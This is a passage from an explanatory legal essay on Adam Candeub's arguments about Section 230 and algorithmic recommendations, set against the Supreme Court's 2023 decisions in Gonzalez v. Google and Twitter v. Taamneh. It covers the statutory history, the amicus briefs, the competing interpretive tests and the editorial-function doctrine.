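# Adam Candeub on Gonzalez v. Google, Twitter v. Taamneh and liability for algorithmic recommendations

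## What did the two cases ask, and what did the Supreme Court decide?

The US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh* on consecutive days in February 2023 and decided both on May 18 of that year. In each case, the family of someone killed by the Islamic State (ISIS) sued companies whose platforms the group used to spread its propaganda. The families objected partly to the hosting of ISIS material and partly to the algorithms that showed it to the users most likely to watch it. Content that a platform's algorithm selects for a particular user, such as YouTube's list of related videos, is called a targeted recommendation. *Gonzalez* was the first case in which the Court agreed to interpret Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from many suits over what their users post, and observers expected the Court to decide whether the statute covers recommendations.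 The Court did not reach that question because it found so little merit in the families' claims under antiterrorism law.

Adam Candeub, a law professor who works on communications and antitrust, wrote to the Court about *Gonzalez* and has written about the subject since. He clerked for a judge on the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court that would later decide both cases), worked at law firms and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and joined the Michigan State University faculty in 2004. In 2019 he went to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. He became its acting head and then a deputy associate attorney general at the Justice Department, according to the FCC biography in TV Technology's *FCC Chair Brendan Carr Fills More Key Staff Positions*. The FCC's *Chairman Carr Congratulates Adam Candeub on Nomination* (2026) dates his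 service as the commission's general counsel from January 2025, although Broadband Breakfast's *Chairman Carr Adds to FCC's Senior Staff* (2025) reported that the chairman announced the appointment on February 4. In July 2026 President Trump nominated him as the assistant attorney general in charge of the Antitrust Division, the post named in the subject line of a letter of support from former department officials, *Nomination of Adam Candeub as Assistant Attorney General, Antitrust Division* (2026). Several Democrats challenged his independence at the confirmation hearing, Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reported.

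### The statute and the problem behind it

Section 230 grew out of libel law. A publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a defamatory statement much as if it had written the statement, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor because it had not reviewed the newsletter at issue.

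Four years later, a New York trial court reached the opposite conclusion about a competitor. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a brokerage firm sued Prodigy for libel after an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy had presented itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete posts. The judge reasoned that a company with this much control was a publisher, and therefore liable even for posts that nobody on its staff had read. Together, the two decisions gave online services a bad incentive, because a service that moderated nothing was safer from liability than one that tried to keep its boards decent and missed something.

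Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had drafted. It has two main protections. Section 230(c)(1) says that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else. Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that removes or restricts material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable." Nearly all the litigation over recommendations concerns the first protection, whose text is not limited to decisions to remove or restrict material.

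The "someone else" in (c)(1) is another "information content provider," which the statute defines as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing online information. More than one party can therefore be the provider of the same item, so a platform that helps develop a post loses protection for that post even if a user wrote most of it.

Courts usually break (c)(1) into three requirements. The defendant must run (or use) an online service, the plaintiff's claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from another content provider. YouTube plainly meets the first. To get around the statute, a plaintiff who objects to a recommendation must therefore argue either that the claim concerns something other than publishing or that the recommendation is itself information that the platform created. The statute does not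 mention recommendations, but it defines online services to include providers of tools that "pick, choose" or "organize" content, and Google relied heavily on those words.

### Two attacks and one appeal

On November 13, 2015, ISIS attackers killed 130 people in Paris, including Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, under the Antiterrorism Act. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that Congress created a civil claim in 1990 for US nationals injured by international terrorism, and extended it in 2016 to cover those who aid and abet an attack (knowingly give it substantial help) or conspire with the attacker. The Gonzalez family claimed both that Google had itself committed terrorism as the Act defines it and that it had helped ISIS to do so.

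The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the suit, holding that Section 230(c)(1) barred most of the claims, including those about recommendations. According to the Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases*, the court reasoned that YouTube's algorithms had merely amplified the ISIS videos and treated them like any others, which did not make Google a developer of them. Section 230 did not bar the family's claims that Google had approved ISIS videos for advertising and shared the proceeds with the group, because a suit over payments does not treat anyone as a publisher. Justia's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023) explains that those claims still failed because the family had not plausibly alleged that Google had an agreement with ISIS, as conspiracy requires, or that it meant to intimidate a population or influence a government, as direct liability requires.

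The second case arose from a shooting in the first hours of 2017, when a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting. The district court dismissed the suit because the facts alleged did not amount to aiding and abetting, so it did not consider Section 230. The Ninth Circuit reversed because it thought the relatives had alleged enough. They claimed that the companies had refused to take meaningful steps against ISIS accounts and had for many years provided services central to the group's growth.

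Both rulings came in the same opinion, on June 22, 2021. Although the allegations were very similar, Google had won *Gonzalez* because of Section 230 and was losing *Taamneh* because no court had yet ruled on Section 230 in that case. The losing side in each case asked the Supreme Court for review, but Twitter wanted the Court to take *Taamneh* only if it also took *Gonzalez*. If the Istanbul complaint in *Taamneh* failed under the Antiterrorism Act, the Paris complaint in *Gonzalez* would probably fail too, whatever Section 230 meant.

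The Court granted both petitions on October 3, 2022. The question in *Gonzalez* was whether (c)(1) protects a service when it makes "targeted recommendations" of other people's information, or only when it performs "traditional editorial functions" such as deciding whether to display or withdraw that information. Under this wording, (c)(1)'s coverage of editorial functions was taken as given, and the only issue was whether recommending is one of them. Candeub also disputes that (c)(1) covers editorial functions. The Supreme Court's official docket, *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., Petitioners v. Google LLC* (2022), lists more than seventy amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people who are not parties to a case. Candeub filed his with the Institute for Free Speech on December 7, 2022, and it was one of eleven in support of neither party.

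At the argument on February 21, 2023, Eric Schnapper, for the family, contended that suggesting a video is different from publishing it, and that the thumbnails and links YouTube generates are YouTube's own information. Malcolm Stewart of the Justice Department argued that Section 230 protected YouTube for hosting ISIS videos and failing to remove them, but not for recommending them, though a plaintiff would still have to show that the recommendations broke some law. Lisa Blatt, for Google, replied that no site can publish an enormous amount of material without arranging it, so a suit over the arrangement is a suit over publishing.

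The justices were wary. Justice Thomas asked how an algorithm could be aiding ISIS if it matched ISIS videos to interested viewers the same way it matched cooking videos to people who cook. Justice Kagan doubted that the Court was the right body to revise the statute. *The Nine Greatest Experts on the Internet, NOT!*, in the National Law Review, takes its title from her remark about the justices' lack of expertise. Justice Barrett asked whether the Court would need to reach Section 230 if the plaintiffs lost the next day's case, *Taamneh*. By the National Law Review's account, the justices were far more comfortable in that argument, on February 22, interpreting "knowingly providing substantial assistance" than they had been applying a statute older than modern algorithms.

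### Why the Istanbul claim failed

Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court in *Taamneh*. The opinion begins with *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals decision, because Congress had named it as the framework for aiding-and-abetting claims under the Act. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed a homeowner during a break-in. His partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the books and handled the money from his stolen goods for years. The appeals court held her liable for the killing, although she was not present and had not planned it.

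*Halberstam* requires three things. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused injury; the defendant must have been generally aware of its part in illegal activity; and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. The Court accepted that the relatives had alleged the first two. ISIS had committed the attack, and the companies knew that ISIS used their platforms. The decision therefore depended on the third requirement.

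*Halberstam* lists six factors for that element, including the amount of help, the defendant's state of mind and the relationship between helper and wrongdoer. The Ninth Circuit had considered them one by one. Thomas thought this missed their purpose, which is to determine whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong so as to make it succeed. Knowledge and assistance also have to be weighed together: the smaller or more remote the help, the stronger the proof must be that the defendant meant to further the wrong. The wrong in question was the Reina attack, but the Ninth Circuit had in effect asked whether the companies had helped ISIS in general.

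The relatives had described three forms of help. The first was the platforms themselves, which ISIS could use on the same terms as anyone else. Thomas compared the companies to phone and internet providers, which do not become accomplices to a drug deal just because the dealers arranged it by phone, even if a conference-call feature made the sale easier.

The relatives also argued that using algorithms to recommend ISIS content went beyond passive aid. Thomas disagreed. In a passage that the Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh* reproduces, he called the algorithms "merely part of that infrastructure" and wrote that, as presented to the Court, they appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content," matching any content with any user likely to view it. In his view, once the algorithms were running, the companies had at most stood back and watched. Candeub later used this description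 of the algorithms in his own argument about Section 230.

That left the failure to remove ISIS accounts. Under the common law, people are rarely liable for failing to act unless they had a duty to act. The relatives had identified no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers after learning that they were using its service for illegal purposes.

There was also little to connect the companies' conduct to the nightclub attack. The relatives did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that the gunman had ever used them. Their theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere, and the Court thought that only very pervasive and deliberate support could justify such broad liability. The separate claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS failed because the relatives had not alleged how much money was involved,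 and it might have been only fifty dollars.

The justices called the algorithms "agnostic" based only on what the relatives had alleged, because the case was at the pleading stage and there was no evidence of how the algorithms worked. Thomas also left open whether a platform could be liable if it consciously and selectively chose to promote a terrorist group's content. Justice Jackson wrote a short concurrence to stress that the Court's account of the algorithms rested on these particular complaints, and that other allegations and records might lead to different conclusions.

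Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* concedes that the result may be correct but objects to how the Court described the algorithms, even on these complaints. The objection has some force, because a company that builds a system to choose what each user sees next, and keeps it running, is doing more than what "stood back and watched" suggests. But the judgment probably does not depend on that phrase, since a recommendation can be an act of the company and still fall well short of knowing, substantial help with a particular shooting.

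### Why the Court then left Section 230 alone

The *Gonzalez* opinion is unsigned and runs to about three pages. The family's aiding-and-abetting allegations were materially the same as those that had just failed in *Taamneh*. Their revenue-sharing claims had already failed in the Ninth Circuit, and they had not asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. Because the complaint therefore seemed to state "little, if any," plausible claim, the Court declined to interpret Section 230. It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of *Taamneh*. According to Justia's summary, the Court held that the complaint fails to state a claim for aiding and abetting, but that is a little too strong. The justices said that much, "if not all," of the complaint seemed to fail, and left the final decision, along with any request to amend, to the lower court.

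The ACLU welcomed the outcome while noting that it had made a ruling on Section 230 and recommendation algorithms unnecessary. The Court therefore left open the question on which it had granted review. It did not decide whether a claim over a targeted recommendation treats the platform as a publisher or speaker of the recommended item, or whether, or when, a recommendation is information that the platform itself has created or developed, which would make the platform an information content provider. *Taamneh* does not resolve either issue, because whether an algorithm's operator is culpable for a terrorist attack is separate from whether Section 230 bars the suit. A plaintiff with a stronger underlying claim, for instance under state product-liability law, could raise both issues again.

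Because the Supreme Court vacated the judgment, the Ninth Circuit's Section 230 ruling in *Gonzalez* was no longer binding. Earlier appellate decisions that protected recommendations remained binding in their own circuits. One was the Second Circuit's 2019 ruling in *Force v. Facebook*, a suit over attacks by Hamas.

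## When does Candeub count a recommendation as the platform's own speech?

Candeub gave two answers to the question the Court left open. In the December 2022 brief, he and two lawyers from the Institute for Free Speech argued that a recommendation is the platform's own if the platform helped to create or develop it. In an essay the week after the February argument, he counted it as the platform's own only if it conveys a message that viewers would likely understand. The two answers mostly agree on simple cases. They differ when a company ranks content by its own criteria but has no particular message to convey, which probably describes much of what large platforms do.

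### The brief's line between transmission and development

In *Brief of Amici Curiae Institute for Free Speech and Professor Adam Candeub*, Kolde, Gura and Candeub criticized both parties' positions as too simple. Google claimed immunity for all its algorithmic recommendations, while the family, as the three read its argument, denied that a platform could ever have immunity for recommending. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and some algorithms carry out the platform's own judgments while others respond to what users do.

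They drew the line using Section 230's definition of an information content provider, which depends on who created or developed the information. They treated the recommendation itself, rather than the recommended video, as that information. If YouTube merely transmits others' recommendations, Section 230(c)(1) applies. If the recommendations result from Google's own input or its "internal criteria," Google is the one recommending, and its speech has whatever protection the First Amendment provides but none from Section 230.

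Their example of transmission is Twitter's original feed, which listed posts in chronological order. The order tells readers who posted before whom, but any way of presenting material conveys some basic information of this kind, and they did not think that amounted to development. Their contrasting example is an algorithm that deletes every post the platform judges to be misinformation, though they said only that this "might constitute" development. The example is a little odd, because deleting one post adds nothing to the posts that remain. Presumably they thought the resulting feed reflects the company's opinion about what is true, which a chronological list does not.

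The authors also thought it mattered who asks the algorithm for recommendations. YouTube's recommendations might pass along other people's speech, reflect users' deliberate choices, or be Google's own speech. Elsewhere in the brief, they wrote that users should decide whether to ask for or accept recommendations. They did not develop this point, but it could be important. Someone who types a search query has asked for a ranked list, but someone who finishes a video and sees ten more beside it may not have asked for any recommendations.

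The lower courts had dismissed the suit before anyone gathered evidence about the algorithms, so the Court could not tell from any of this whether YouTube should win. Kolde and colleagues therefore asked the justices to reverse the Ninth Circuit and send the case back for fact-finding. Although they supported neither party, this would have helped the family, which had lost in the lower courts and would have had a chance to examine how YouTube's system worked.

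The line Candeub draws would also have been expensive for platforms. Much of the practical value of Section 230 is that a defendant can end a suit before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. If immunity depends on how a particular algorithm works, a platform will often have to go through discovery to find out whether it is immune. When several justices raised the prospect of endless lawsuits, Candeub had little patience with the concern because he thought they should apply the statute as Congress wrote it. That reply is fair if the text clearly requires his line, but it is less persuasive if "development" is ambiguous, because a court choosing between plausible readings can reasonably ask which one is workable.

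### The essay's test: does the algorithm convey a message?

In his essay *The Supreme Court's First Crack at Section 230(c)(1)*, published on the legal blog Ius & Iustitium in early 2023, Candeub asked when YouTube's presentation of other people's speech becomes YouTube's own expression. He treated algorithms as acts that platforms perform on their users' speech. Acts are not usually speech, but the Supreme Court has long treated some of them as speech under the First Amendment, and Candeub borrowed the Court's test for identifying them.

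Candeub argued that YouTube's algorithms are its speech only if YouTube intends them to communicate a "particularized message" and viewers would likely understand it. He adapted this test by analogy from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which a college student had hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. The Supreme Court held that the display was protected expression because it met both conditions. Candeub added that the message must come in a "coherent verbal product." This seems stricter than *Spence*, where the display contained no words.

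Candeub wrote that he had worked out this answer in a law review article. The most likely candidate is "Editorial Decision-Making and the First Amendment," published in the Journal of Free Speech Law in 2022. He listed it for the Senate in his *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees*.

The test tends to favor Google when applied to YouTube. Candeub thought targeted recommendations were closer to Twitter's chronological feed than to an algorithm that promotes a viewpoint. He compared them to the Dewey decimal system, which libraries use to shelve books by subject, and to a librarian who directs readers to relevant books. Neither expresses much beyond "you might be interested in this." But he did not consider the matter settled and wanted the case sent back for discovery. The "Twitter files," internal company documents that Elon Musk had released to journalists, had persuaded him that some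 algorithms are less benign and that outsiders had much to learn about them.

The library comparison works well for whether a recommendation expresses a viewpoint, but less well for the question under Section 230, which is who created or developed "information." Information can exist without any viewpoint or message. A Dewey number is itself information that somebody created, since a cataloguer had to decide what the book was about. A less important difference is that a library shelves a book in the same place for every reader, while YouTube can show each viewer a different list.

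Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* rejects the comparison for a different reason. It argues that a recommendation is an opinion, which the First Amendment protects even when it is expressed through an algorithm. This may be right as constitutional law, but it is awkward to combine with a Section 230 defense, because if the recommendation is YouTube's opinion, it is hard to see how another information content provider supplied it.

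A First Amendment test may also be the wrong test for Section 230. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* criticizes judges who infer that if curation is a platform's own expression under the Constitution, it must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230. On this view, the two bodies of law are separate, and a right to arrange other people's posts does not turn any of those posts into the platform's speech. Candeub's test makes a similar inference, since an algorithm expressive enough to count as speech falls outside (c)(1). He could answer that the statute uses the word "speaker," so courts need some account of when a platform is speaking. But Congress defined "information content provider," and the definition does not mention messages or audiences.

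Candeub's test is contestable even within First Amendment law. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about who could march in a Boston parade, the Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects expression even when it has no narrow, succinctly stated message. A parade organizer who lets in almost everyone still expresses something by the selection. If the same is true of a feed, the test will miss some of the platform's own expression.

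### Four feeds under both tests

The table applies the brief's line and the essay's test to the same four feeds. Candeub addressed all but two of these combinations himself. The entries for ranking by clicks under the essay's test and viewpoint demotion under the brief's line are inferences from what he wrote about similar cases.

| Feed | Brief: transmission or development? | Essay: a particularized message? |
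|---|---|---|
| Posts in chronological order | Transmission. The order adds only basic information. | Hardly any. Users' speech. |
| Posts ranked by clicks | Probably transmission, because the ranking responds to users' behavior. | Probably none. Users' speech. |
| YouTube's related videos | Unknown without evidence about the algorithm. | Little beyond "you might be interested in this." Probably users' speech. |
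| A feed that demotes one viewpoint | Probably development, because the platform applies its own judgment. | Yes, if the platform intends a message that viewers would likely understand. Then the platform's speech. |

Ranking by clicks is the hardest of the four to classify under the brief. Kolde and colleagues gave it as an example of an algorithm that may simply respond to "external inputs." The clicks come from users, but the company chose to rank by clicks instead of by date, and that choice looks like an internal criterion. Almost every ranking algorithm combines users' data with a rule the company chose. The brief does not explain which should matter more, so a court could use its language to reach either result.

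The essay's test avoids this problem, because a list of the most-clicked posts conveys no particular message, whoever chose the rule. The same point has since come up in a First Amendment challenge by TikTok, Meta and Google to a California law. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that feeds built on behavioral profiling are not expressive because they select content according to users' behavior, not the content's message or viewpoint. Calvert (2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila denied the companies a preliminary injunction, finding no proof that such feeds carry a message of the company's own or embody a human editor's choices. Although the companies lost that motion, the same finding would help them with Section 230 under Candeub's essay, because a feed with no message is not the platform's speech.

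Suppose that YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects each viewer to keep watching, and gives extra weight to those that earn more from advertising. Under the brief's distinction, Google is making the recommendation itself, because it chose these criteria for its own reasons, and (c)(1) does not protect it. Under the essay's test, the recommendations are not Google's speech, because the company is not trying to tell viewers anything about the videos and viewers would not learn its criteria from the list. The disagreement is large because it covers the commercial ranking systems that plaintiffs are most likely to complain about.

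Secret demotion of a viewpoint raises a similar difficulty. Candeub thought viewers could reasonably detect a message in an algorithm that elevates one viewpoint over another. Sometimes they could, but a platform that quietly makes certain posts harder to find may be trying to avoid notice. His own example undercuts the point somewhat, since the public learned what Twitter had been doing only after internal documents were released. Read literally, the particularized-message test counts open favoritism as the platform's speech but may count well-hidden favoritism as mere handling of users' speech. The brief's approach is more sensible here because it depends on what the platform did, not on what the audience perceived.

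Candeub's essay implies that a platform might lack immunity even if its algorithm conveyed no message. He also argued that (c)(1) does not apply when a platform wrongs a user through its own action. Under his publishing-element reading, it bars only claims, such as libel, in which publishing users' content is a legal element. A fraud claim might therefore survive regardless of what the algorithm expressed.

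Candeub may not have seen the two formulations as conflicting. In *Should SCOTUS Dismiss The Consequential Section 230 Case, Gonzales v. Google?* (2023), an op-ed published in The Federalist on the day of the argument, he asked whether the recommendations result from YouTube's "own beliefs or values and its desire to communicate them." This wording combines the brief's focus on where a recommendation comes from with the essay's focus on communication. The two formulations would be consistent if a platform "develops" information only when it adds a message of its own, but that reading would require dropping or heavily qualifying the brief's statement about internal criteria.

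### Can recommending be separated from publishing?

The family's theory was simpler: YouTube's recommendations are YouTube's own information, so courts need not ask how the algorithm works or whether it expresses anything. But the family did not keep to one version of this theory. According to the Federalist Society's *Four Things to Watch in Gonzalez v. Google*, the family first asked about "targeted recommendations," then asked in its opening brief when Section 230(c)(1) protects recommendations in general. In its reply brief, it told the Court not to create a special rule for recommendations at all.

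The Justice Department also wanted to hold YouTube responsible for its recommendations, but relied more on the company's design. According to Truth on the Market's *Does the DOJ’s Approach in Gonzalez Point the Way Toward Section 230* (2023), the department's position was that using an algorithm to amplify certain content is a design choice that goes beyond hosting. The department drew on the Ninth Circuit's 2008 *Roommates.com* decision, in which a housing site lost protection for requiring users to answer questions about matters such as their sex and sexual orientation. The analogy is imperfect because Roommates.com helped produce the allegedly discriminatory answers, while YouTube did not help make the ISIS videos.

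Google's main response was that displaying anything online already involves recommending it. A site has to put something at the top of the page, and that item gets more attention than those below it. Reason (2023) reported that Google's brief said the family and the government had "no coherent theory" that would spare search results and other basic tools for organizing information. Google warned that Amazon and TripAdvisor would be exposed as well. Project DISCO's *Fate of Internet May Hang With Supreme Court Case* (2023) counted 48 briefs in support of Google and 19 in support of the family. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Gonzalez v. Google Amicus Brief* (2023) opposed an exception for recommendations, arguing that allowing suits over them would in effect undermine all of Section 230.

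The R Street Institute, a think tank, compared YouTube to a newspaper. It argued that YouTube should not lose its immunity for labeling a video "up next," just as a newspaper does not lose any legal protection it has when an editor puts a story on the front page or tells readers that it continues on page 25. The comparison suggests that placement is part of what publishers do. But newspapers are liable for what they print on any page, so the comparison cannot show how far Congress meant to extend an immunity that newspapers lack.

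Candeub accepted that every arrangement conveys something but denied that this is enough to make it the platform's own speech. According to the brief, chronological order adds some information, but merely arranging posts does not develop information. This position is better than the family's because a site could sort its material in some basic way without losing protection, and a court could still find that a more opinionated feed was the platform's own speech. Justice Jackson asked at the argument whether recommendations really differ from the core conduct that Section 230 protects, and an answer of "always" or "never" was not very helpful.

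The brief does not say how much a platform must add before a recommendation counts as its own speech. A list of this week's most popular videos adds more information than a chronological list, and a list headed "recommended for you" adds still more. Search is especially hard to classify because a search engine ranks pages by elaborate internal criteria. The brief suggests that it matters who asked for the recommendation, which might protect search, but it does not explain how to weigh the user's request against the company's criteria. The essay offers a clearer threshold, though it is so high that Google would probably meet its burden on most ordinary recommendations.

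Briefs from a group of internet law scholars and from a technology trade association argued that publishing includes recommending, because the statute's definition of an access software provider includes the words "pick, choose" and "organize." Candeub conceded that this definition covers targeted recommendations but denied that it determines what "publisher" means. His objection has some merit, because the definition identifies which services can claim protection, and a service can qualify while also creating information of its own. He also pointed to a separate definition of "electronic publishing" in the same telecommunications law. This argument was weaker, because that definition includes "dissemination," which could easily describe showing someone a video.

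A deeper problem is that even if the recommendation is YouTube's own, the harm usually comes from the video. If YouTube recommends a defamatory video with the words "You might be interested in this," those words are not defamatory, and a plaintiff who sues over them still seems to be asking a court to treat YouTube as the publisher of someone else's libel. The brief defines the relevant information as the recommendation, which makes it easier to argue that YouTube created that information but harder to explain why YouTube should be liable for the video's contents.

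This objection has less force where the wrongful act is directing a particular person to particular material. If a librarian hands a bomb-making manual to a man she knows is planning an attack, her liability does not depend on treating her as the manual's publisher. An aiding-and-abetting claim could in principle take this form, although the families in *Gonzalez* and *Taamneh* alleged nothing close to it. Courts have not always accepted the distinction. Walker (2026) recounts that the plaintiff in *M.P. v. Meta* alleged that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had directed Dylann Roof to white supremacist content before he committed the 2015 Charleston massacre. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 made Meta immune.

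## Why does Candeub say Section 230 does not protect editorial decisions as such?

Candeub's two tests for recommendations, which he offered as alternatives in a Federalist Society post, *Gonzalez, Google, and Section 230* (2023), both depend on whose speech a recommendation is. His separate publishing-element reading would matter even if every recommendation were the users' speech. Under this reading, Section 230(c)(1) blocks only claims, such as libel, in which the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant published or spoke a user's content. Most courts have followed the broader editorial-function reading, under which (c)(1) bars suits over a platform's decisions to publish, arrange, withdraw or alter what users post.

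Candeub's argument predates his work on *Gonzalez*. He published "Reading Section 230 as Written" in the Journal of Free Speech Law in 2021 and followed it with a policy brief on the Commerce Department's petition about the statute, *Returning the Communications Decency Act to Its Text and Purpose* (2022).

### Where the editorial-function reading came from

The editorial-function reading goes back to *Zeran v. America Online*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 1997. In 1995, someone posted advertisements on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in them. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received a flood of abusive calls and death threats. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen for similar ones. The court ruled for AOL. Judge J.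 Harvie Wilkinson wrote that Section 230 bars suits that would hold a service liable for "its exercise of a publisher's traditional editorial functions," such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content.

Candeub thinks later courts misread this sentence. In *Section 230, Gonzalez, and the Ghost of FCC Regulation*, a January 2023 post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, he blamed the opinion's sloppy pronouns and argued that Wilkinson meant the editorial decisions of the third party who wrote the content. That reading is hard to accept because the natural antecedent of "its" is the service, and Zeran was complaining about what AOL had done, or failed to do, after the posts went up.

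The statute's sponsors, Cox and Wyden, also think Wilkinson got it right. Both said so to Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the statute, according to Rozenshtein's *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* (2024). NetChoice's *Conservative and Libertarian Groups are Supporting Section 230 in the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes Cox as saying that Congress intended to insulate decisions to present or not to present other people's content. Rozenshtein cautions that the sponsors' views are not conclusive evidence of congressional intent, which is fair, especially when they give those views decades later.

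Candeub has a stronger argument about how far courts have extended *Zeran*. Zeran's injury came from a stranger's post, so the court did not have to decide whether a service is immune when it deletes a user's own post or breaks a promise to that user. Candeub also notes that the Fourth Circuit itself retreated in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), which cited his 2021 article. The court let people sue a background-check company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and limited (c)(1) to claims that depend on the improper content of someone else's information.

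But *Henderson* did not adopt Candeub's reading. A claim that ISIS recruitment videos contributed to an attack depends heavily on the videos' content, so *Henderson* might bar it even though publishing is not an element of the claim. The same court later held Meta immune in *M.P. v. Meta*, the suit over the Charleston massacre.

### Telegraphs and third parties

Kolde and colleagues argued in the December 2022 brief that (c)(1) gives online services the protection that telegraph and telephone companies already had. If a telegraph company delivers a libelous message, the victim can sue the sender. The brief quotes a 1940 appeals decision, *O'Brien v. Western Union*, in which the court said the company's immunity must be broad enough to let it serve the public efficiently. On this view, the court in *Stratton Oakmont* wrongly denied Prodigy the same protection, and Congress restored it.

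The analogy helps explain why a company might be immune for what its customers say and still be liable for cheating them. It is less helpful for recommendations, because telegraph companies did not decide which messages each customer would find interesting. They were also common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination. In a California decision quoted in the brief, the court said that a telephone company's liability is limited partly "in consideration of" such regulation. Section 230 does not require services to carry anyone's posts, and (c)(2) protects services that refuse some.

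Candeub thinks (c)(1) requires the same three-party relationship as the telegraph cases, which involve a sender, a carrier and a victim. He therefore objects to the three-prong test, which consists of the requirements that courts usually find in (c)(1). The third requirement is that the content came from another provider. Kolde and colleagues would accept the test if that provider had to be someone other than the platform and the plaintiff. Person A could then sue a platform for mistreating Person A, but not over Person B's post.

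Courts have often treated the user who sues as the other provider. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a group alleged that Facebook had blocked its page in India for discriminatory reasons, and a federal court in California held that (c)(1) barred the suit. Justice Thomas complained in 2020 that Section 230 now apparently protects companies that discriminate by race when they remove content.

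The text of Section 230 does not clearly support Candeub's fix. It refers to "another information content provider," and a user who sues Facebook is a different provider from Facebook. He could reach the same result more easily from the words "treated as the publisher or speaker," because a group that wants its page restored is not trying to hold Facebook responsible for what the page said.

None of this would have helped the Gonzalez family, because their case involved three parties: ISIS made the videos, YouTube showed them, and the family sued. But it explains Candeub's frustration with the briefing. By his account, the family had asked the Court to review the editorial-function reading but then switched to the three-prong test, which Google also endorsed. Even the brief joined by the R Street Institute, which supported Google, rejected the editorial-function reading as unsupported by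 the text while defending a version of the three-prong test. Neither party therefore argued against that test before the justices.

### Would a broad (c)(1) leave (c)(2) with nothing to do?

Courts try not to read one provision of a statute in a way that makes another redundant. Kolde and colleagues argued that the editorial-function reading of Section 230(c)(1) makes (c)(2) redundant, because (c)(2) protects only good-faith removals of certain kinds of material. If (c)(1) already protected every removal, for any reason, Congress would have had little need to write those limits.

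The limits matter especially to Candeub because he reads them strictly. In a 2021 article, he and Eugene Volokh, a law professor then at UCLA, argued that "otherwise objectionable" covers only material similar to the other items on the list, such as obscenity and harassment. On that reading, (c)(2) would not protect a platform that deletes political posts it dislikes, and Candeub suspects this is why platforms rely on (c)(1). He also points out that (c)(2) says a service shall not be "held liable," while (c)(1) says only that it shall not be "treated as" a publisher or speaker.

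If (c)(1) were read broadly, (c)(2) would still have some effect. Part of (c)(2) protects companies that give others the technical means to block material, such as makers of filtering software. The rest could protect a platform that removes something it helped to create, which (c)(1) would not cover. But these are narrow uses for a provision that Congress wrote mainly to encourage moderation, and Candeub's argument is strong when the dispute is about removal.

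The surplusage argument has little force when the dispute is about recommendations. Section 230(c)(2) does not cover decisions to show something, so (c)(1) can protect those decisions without making (c)(2) redundant. The argument may remove "withdraw" from Wilkinson's list of editorial functions, but it leaves "publish," the function Google needed (c)(1) to protect.

### Choosing among moderation policies

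In their brief, Kolde and colleagues also argue that Congress wanted users to be able to choose among online services with different moderation policies, from strict to completely hands-off. In 1995, most people reached these services by telephone, and each company offered its own enclosed collection of news, bulletin boards and other services. Prodigy was the family-friendly one. Kolde and colleagues cite the statute's stated policy of encouraging technologies that "maximize user control" over the information people receive.

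This kind of competition depends on promises that users can believe. Suppose a new platform promises never to remove lawful political posts. If (c)(1) bars suits for breach of contract and fraud over removals, as several courts have held, users cannot enforce that promise and have less reason to switch. The brief adds that a dominant platform might like this, since its competitors cannot credibly offer anything different. This is probably the best policy argument for Candeub's reading, and it does not depend on a preference for less moderation, since a parent who chose a service for its promise of strict filtering would also be unable to enforce that promise.

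However, the argument is selective about what Congress intended. Section 230, officially titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, also lists preserving a free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" among its policies. Rozenshtein finds several potentially conflicting goals in the statute, including free expression and protecting children from indecent material.

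The brief also overreads the conference report, the explanation that House and Senate negotiators attached to the final bill. Kolde and colleagues take the report's denial of protection for "cancelbotting" as a rejection of (c)(1) protection for censorship and deletion. But the passage describes recipients who delete a message from other people's computer systems without permission or any right to do so, not a platform that deletes a post from its own servers.

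### Which claims would get past (c)(1)?

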